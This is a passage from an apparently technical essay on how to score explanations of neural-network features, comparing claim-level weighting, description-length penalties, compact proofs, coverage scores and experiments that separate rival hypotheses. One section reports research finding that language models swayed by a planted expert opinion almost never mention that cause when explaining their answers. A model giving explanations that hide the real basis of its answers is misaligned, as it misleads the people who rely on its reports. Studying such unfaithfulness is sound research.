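Jiang and colleagues tested Core only on factual text. In work on neural networks, neither Bazzani and Mossing's claim accuracy nor Dingeto's share of grounded claims weights claims by how informative they are. Bazzani and Mossing came closest when they told their judge to give almost no credit for true but vague claims, but the judge had to decide which claims were vague, and the descriptions still became slightly vaguer.

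Core's probabilities would not transfer directly to explanations of neural networks. A model trained on everyday sentences can estimate how likely it is that a famous person plays football, but it has little basis for estimating how likely a feature is to fire on the names of French cities.

Researchers could measure how much information a claim carries by testing it on other features chosen at random. The claim "It is silent on most tokens" would be true of almost all of them, so it would carry almost no information. A claim that was true of none of 200 features would probably be true of fewer than 1.5% of all features, and so carry at least 6 bits. Testing an explanation with ten claims this way would take 2,000 judgements. Testing explanations for all 16,384 features of a small sparse autoencoder would take about 33 million, although many explanations would share claims, which would need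 testing only once.

The weights would also depend on which reader the scorer assumes. An auditor with the transcript open already knows that the text is about Korean history, so an NLA's claim that it is adds almost no information. For someone who sees only the NLA's description, the same claim might be the most useful one. If an audit is about what the model was thinking, a scorer could treat the whole transcript as background knowledge. Claims about the text would then add almost nothing to the score, which would depend on the claims that are hardest to check.

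Information weights can also reward odd details. An explainer that has seen the example passages could write that the feature fired on "Lyon" in a passage that also mentioned a bakery and a flat tyre. That claim might have had a probability of one in a million, which would make it worth 20 bits. Adding it to the original four claims about the French-city feature would raise the weighted score from 6/12 to 26/32, or 0.81. This true but useless detail would raise the weighted score as much as six obvious claims raised the plain score. Limiting the weight of any single claim or checking claims for relevance would reduce this problem.

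The entailment model would also need background knowledge of the subject. "It fires on Lyon" follows from the claim about French cities only given that Lyon is in France. If the model misses an entailment, the padding stays in, and if it detects a false one, it may remove a real discovery. Comparing claims in pairs also misses claims that follow only from several others together. For example, "It fires on the same words as feature 12" and "Feature 12 fires on the names of French cities" jointly imply that this feature fires on the names of French cities, but neither implies it alone.

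Removing an implied claim before the judge sees it can also discard useful evidence. If the first test of the claim that a feature fires on the names of French cities is unreliable, a second test on "Limoges" can make that claim much more credible. If the judge confirms that claim but denies that the feature fires on place names, at least one verdict must be wrong. A scorer could use the results of such tests to revise the confidence assigned to the stronger claim, without counting the implied claim as a separate success.

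## Can scoring the explanation as a whole remove the reward for padding?

Core and information weights require a scorer to judge each claim separately, either by estimating how probable it was beforehand or by checking which other claims entail it. Other scores apply to the explanation as a whole. They penalize its length, reward what it covers, or depend on whether an experiment can distinguish it from rival explanations.

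### Charging for length

Under the minimum description length principle, the best explanation is the one that lets a sender transmit the data in the fewest bits. The sender transmits the explanation first, then whatever else the receiver needs to recover the data. The total cost is

L(E) + L(D | E),

where L(E) is the length of the explanation E, and L(D | E) is the length of the data D for a receiver who already has E.

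Suppose the receiver has a text of 100,000 tokens, and the sender must tell them which tokens activate the French-city feature. The feature is active on 1,000, and an efficient list of these takes about 8,079 bits. If "It fires on the names of French cities" is right for all but 100 tokens, the sender can transmit that sentence and a list of the exceptions. The list takes 1,141 bits, and in the table each word of explanation adds 10 bits. The example also assumes that 50 of the exceptions are "Paris" and two are "Nantes", and that the feature never fires on "Paris" or "Nantes".

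| Explanation | Bits for the explanation | Bits for the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8,079 | 8,079 |
| "It fires on the names of French cities" | 80 | 1,141 | 1,221 |
| The French-city sentence, plus "It fires on some place names" | 140 | 1,141 | 1,281 |
| The French-city sentence, plus "but not on Paris" | 120 | 620 | 740 |
| The French-city sentence, plus "but not on Nantes" | 120 | 1,121 | 1,241 |

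The sentence about place names adds 60 bits and saves none. A paraphrase, a near-tautology or a generality would also add bits without saving any. The penalty for added bits also discourages odd details, which information weights can reward. A sentence about one passage with a bakery and a flat tyre would take well over 100 bits, while listing one exception directly takes only about 10.

The last row shows the main drawback, which is that whether a true detail is worth including depends on how much text the scorer uses. The feature ignores "Nantes", and an auditor might want to know that, but stating it takes 40 bits and saves only 20. With ten times as much text in the same proportions, it would save about 200 bits and be worth including. More text also reduces the relative penalty for padding. The redundant sentence raises the total by about 5% here, but by only 0.5% with ten times the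 text.

The penalty per word is arbitrary too. At 4 bits a word, the remark about Nantes would incur a 16-bit penalty, which its gain in score would offset. A language model could set each word's penalty by how surprising the word is, but a paraphrase is easy to predict right after the original, so its penalty would be small. The largest penalties would fall on unexpected words, which are often the informative ones.

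### Description length for sparse autoencoders

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, used description length to compare sparse autoencoders. Their sender transmits which features are active and how strongly, along with the dictionary that turns these numbers back into activations. The sender transmits the dictionary only once, so with enough data it hardly affects the total. The cost per token is then at most about

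L₀ × (B + log₂ D),

where L₀ is the number of active features, B is the number of bits for each feature's strength, and D is the number of features in the dictionary. A sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 with 65 active features out of 25,000, at 7 bits each, needs 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 numbers of the original activation at the same precision takes 5,376 bits.

If researchers valued only sparsity, the ideal dictionary would have a separate entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. Only one feature would be active at a time, but the dictionary would just list memorised texts. Ayonrinde and colleagues report that it needs 13,993 bits per token. Their formula gives about 2,006, and the higher figure seems to come from multiplying B by log₂ D instead of adding them. The sparse autoencoder needs the fewest bits under either figure, but it recovers only 93% of the variation in the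 activations, while they treat the other two methods as exact.

The ranking also depends on B. At 17 bits per strength, the formula gives 2,055 bits for the sparse autoencoder and 2,016 for the memorised texts, so only the enormous number of bits needed to describe the dictionary itself would rule out the memorised texts. The researchers make B less arbitrary by reducing the precision until the error reaches a set tolerance, but they still have to choose that tolerance.

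A penalty on description length can limit redundancy among features. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for French text and one for text about food, and training could add a third for French text about food. The third would always make the activations sparser, because one feature could replace two. But if each topic covers 10% of tokens and they occur independently, Ayonrinde and colleagues' method gives 0.938 bits per token for two features and 0.954 for three, so adding the third lengthens the description. If instead 90% of French text is about food and 90% of text about food is French, two features still take 0.938 bits but three take only 0.598, so adding the third shortens it.

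They also trained sparse autoencoders on images of handwritten digits and compared the ones that had the same reconstruction error. The one with the shortest description had features that looked like pen strokes. Much larger dictionaries stored nearly whole digits, and much smaller ones stored fragments. But they treated the features themselves as the explanation and did not score English descriptions of them, so they did not show that penalizing length removes redundant sentences.

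Scoring the explanation as a whole, by the number of bits it takes, may remove less padding than expected. Ayonrinde and colleagues prefer a code that sends "animal" first and mentions birds only when an animal is present, because this takes fewer bits than separate features for birds and for other animals. The better a code exploits the fact that birds are animals, the fewer bits it takes to say "animal" as well as "bird".

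### Shorter proofs of the same guarantee

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) penalize proofs about a model for their length. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. After examining one, they concluded that it attends more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to most. Measurements on the other models supported this account.

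A proof here is a calculation on the model's weights that returns a minimum accuracy, together with an argument that the true accuracy cannot be lower. The simplest proof runs the model on all 16.8 million possible inputs. Someone who understands the model can skip most of them, but must assume the worst case for any part of the model that the explanation doesn't cover. The table shows averages over the 151 models, whose true accuracy averaged 99.9%.

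| What the proof uses | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: it checks every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| The model's division into separate paths | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| The full account of attention and copying | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same account, but ignoring that some quantities barely vary | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The last two proofs are about equally long, so the one that guarantees 70.2% shows more understanding. It is harder to choose between the proof that guarantees 95.3% and one a sixteenth as long that guarantees 70.2%. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees across 102 kinds of proof.

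An obvious or implied claim doesn't raise the score, because it neither strengthens the guarantee nor saves any operations. If the proof has to check the claim, the proof gets longer. But the score applies only to the calculation, so a writer could add twenty sentences to the accompanying English text without changing the strength of the guarantee or the number of operations.

A correct explanation can also get too little credit. The researchers found that a simple approximation closely matched one part of the model. But when they approximated the three matrices behind that part separately, they had to assume that the small errors combined in the worst possible way, which made the guarantee useless. The errors did not actually combine this way, but the researchers had no short explanation of why.

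Later work still links understanding to proof length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to test an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) reports that Wu and colleagues used a more detailed account of networks that learn algebraic group operations to obtain a stronger guarantee at the same proof length, so the extra detail was worthwhile in that case.

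Researchers had to write each of these proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* outlines a general method based on crosscoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but use one set of features to reconstruct several layers. So far the method gives useful guarantees only for single layers, not for a whole model, partly because many features affect the same neuron. In one layer of a small model, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 10% of the performance that the full set of features recovered. Adding a training penalty on such overlaps raised this to 63%.

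### Rewarding coverage

A length charge discourages a writer from saying too much, while a coverage score discourages saying too little. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, adopted one called F1@K for factual text. If S of a text's T claims have support, its precision is P = S/T, which is the confirmed fraction. Its recall is R = S/K, up to a maximum of 1, where K is the number of supported claims needed for full marks. The score combines the two:

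F1@K = 2PR / (P + R).

The formula does not restrict what the K claims are about. When K is 10, the explanation of the French-city feature with two true and two false claims scores as follows.

| Explanation | Confirmed fraction | F1@10 |
|---|---|---|
| The original four claims | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| The original four and six safe additions | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Four claims that are all true and informative | 1.00 | 0.57 |

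Padding raises F1@10 more than it raises the confirmed fraction, because each safe claim improves both precision and recall. The padded explanation also scores higher than a short one with no mistakes.

While S is below K, the formula simplifies to 2S / (T + K). Adding a claim then raises the expected score whenever its chance of being true is more than half the current score. This encourages useful guesses, such as that the feature ignores Paris. That guess has a 40% chance of being right, and it raises F1@10 from 0.29 to 0.32 even though it lowers the expected confirmed fraction. But the formula also encourages every kind of padding. Once S reaches K, adding claims no longer improves recall, though safe ones can still raise precision.

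Song and colleagues remove some padding before they compute the score. Their annotators complained that an earlier scorer, SAFE, had extracted overlapping claims such as "Longwood House is a place" and "Longwood House is a Napoleonic Museum", and trivial ones such as "3.2 is a number". Their own claim splitter extracts only claims that a search could verify and keeps each claim's details together. Annotators preferred its lists in 93% of comparisons, but they were judging which list had the least unverifiable content, not which was least redundant. Some padding can still get through, because a true, obvious claim can also be verifiable.

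Another problem is that the score depends on K, which Song and colleagues set to the median number of claims that a group of models makes on the same kind of task. K therefore depends on which models are in the group. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses this score as its main measure but describes K as the median number of supported claims. If K were 20, the padded explanation above would score 0.53 instead of 0.80. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* found that the choice of K affected results more than any of the five training methods it compared. In the same study, removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that wrote long answers.

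*Learning to Reason for Factuality* rejects K as a poor estimate of how many claims a good answer should contain, and instead reports the number of supported claims. This avoids an arbitrary quota, but a writer can raise the count without limit by adding trivial claims.

### Fixing the list beforehand

Coverage is a better measure when the scorer decides in advance what an explanation should contain. In *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*, He, Yen and colleagues (2025) gave language models a list of claims and asked for a text containing every claim on the list and nothing else. Precision is the share of the text's claims that match one on the list, and recall is the share of the list that appears in the text. Two claims match only if they mean the same thing.

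Suppose the list for the French-city feature has four claims, and the original explanation gets two of them right. Its precision and recall are both 2/4, so it scores 0.50. Of the six safe additions, only "It responds when the text names a city in France" matches anything on the list. Precision falls to 3/10 and recall stays at 2/4, so the score falls to 0.38. Entailed claims, near-tautologies and generalities now lower the score unless they are on the list.

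Paraphrases still raise the score. Ten rewordings of the two correct claims would bring precision to 12/14 and the score to 0.63. He and colleagues require the list to contain no duplicates, but their formula does not remove duplicates from the text. A scorer could fix this by counting each item on the list only once.

A fixed list can also penalise discoveries, because a correct claim about something the list's author didn't know lowers precision. For most features and activations, nobody knows enough to write the list. Researchers have come closest with networks whose workings they know because they built them.

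### Experiments that separate rivals

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used 84 small transformers built to follow known programs. They wrote reference descriptions for 163 parts of these networks, then asked language-model agents to work out what each part does. An agent observes a part's activity, proposes a hypothesis and designs an experiment to test it. If the experiment refutes the hypothesis, the agent tries another.

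Human raters gave each planned experiment one of three scores:

- **2:** It directly tests the main prediction and distinguishes the hypothesis from similar alternatives.
- **1:** It is relevant but indirect, bundles several claims together, or leaves important alternatives open.
- **0:** It does not test the hypothesis.

One of the networks computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". An agent proposed that a certain attention head reads which earlier tokens are "x" and records the running fraction. The agent planned to replace the head's output with its average and see whether the network's answers changed. The plan scored 1 because the experiment could show that the head matters but not how it works. The head might average over all earlier tokens equally, or it might pay more attention to the "x" tokens. The difference mattered because an agent wrongly described this head as favouring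 "x" tokens.

The table shows results for the four language models that acted as agents. The plan scores cover 17 parts, and the other columns cover the whole benchmark.

| Model | Planned experiments (0 to 2) | Code that ran without errors | Final descriptions (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.71 | 52% | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.41 | 80% | 0.59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.24 | 93% | 0.58 |
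| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.71 | 62% | 0.25 |

GPT-5.4 designed the best experiments but did not write the best descriptions, apparently because its code often failed. When the researchers removed the testing stage, description scores fell for all four models, by 0.01 to 0.07.

This scale gives no credit for padding with implied claims, because each plan gets a single score regardless of how many claims the hypothesis makes. It also discourages adding unrelated claims, because the agent's experiments must test those too. However, an agent can earn full marks by claiming less. The claim "This head matters for the task" needs only the simple experiment that scored 1 in the example. Khan and colleagues score the final description separately, which could penalize such vague claims.

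The ratings were also fairly subjective. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, two raters reached only 0.37 on the plans, compared with 0.83 on the final descriptions. The benchmark's official scores therefore exclude plan quality.

### Stating what would falsify a claim

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, proposes deciding before an experiment which result would count against a claim. The researcher then runs a control that resembles the real experiment as closely as possible but leaves out the thing the claim is about. The evidence for the claim is the difference between the two effects:

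specificity = (effect of the real intervention) − (effect of the control).

Eftekharizadeh applied this to whether language models' explanations of their answers include the real cause. Before each multiple-choice question, the model was shown a statement that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. Yet three of the four models tested attributed their answer to the expert in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%.

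A model might still use the expert's opinion internally without mentioning it. In one model, Eftekharizadeh found a direction in the activations that very accurately predicted which option the expert had named. Changing the activations along that direction affected the explanation more than changing them along a random direction with similar geometry, which suggests that the model was using the expert's opinion.

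Eftekharizadeh then repeated the procedure with the expert's choices scrambled, so that the new direction could not represent them. Changing the activations along this direction still produced 61% to 76% of the original effect. Most of the effect therefore did not depend on which option the expert had named, and Eftekharizadeh concluded that the evidence did not establish the claim.

A fourth model did pass one such test, but the real intervention and the control changed its activations by different amounts. The experiment also changed which option the expert named and whether the expert agreed with the model's answer at the same time. A failed test is inconclusive too, because the model might use the expert's opinion in a way that the experiment could not detect.

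This standard excludes near-tautologies such as "It fires on text related to its concept", because no result could count against them. It also gives no credit for generalities that hold equally well in the control, much as shuffling explanations between features reveals them. It offers less protection against implied claims and paraphrases, because each could pass its own test whenever the original claim does. A scorer that counted those passes would reward padding, as the confirmed fraction does.

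### Choosing the rivals

Eftekharizadeh's result passed when compared with a random direction but failed when compared with the scrambled one, so the choice of comparison decided the outcome. That choice also decides the outcome of tests on a feature. For example, a researcher might compare "It fires on the names of French cities" with two broader explanations.

| Token | French cities | Any place in France | Any city |
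|---|---|---|---|
| "Limoges" | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| "Loire" | Silent | Fires | Silent |
| "Berlin" | Silent | Silent | Fires |

"Limoges" was a useful test when the alternatives were tourist destinations and football clubs, but it cannot separate these three explanations. The researcher needs "Loire" to rule out the explanation that it fires on any place in France, and "Berlin" to rule out the one that it fires on any city. If the only rival were "It fires on musical keys", one test on "Limoges" would make the French-city explanation look excellent. If a scorer lets writers choose the rival explanations, they will tend to choose weak ones.

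One less arbitrary choice is the explanation itself with one claim deleted. Adding "It fires on some place names" to the French-city explanation changes no prediction, so no test can distinguish the longer version from the shorter one, and the scorer can drop the claim. "But not on Nantes" does change a prediction, so a single test on that word can justify keeping the claim, even though a length penalty would remove it. This method resembles the minimality test for circuits. Like other deletion tests, it could wrongly reject both a claim and its paraphrase, because deleting either one alone changes no prediction. The scorer should therefore make each deletion permanent before trying the next.
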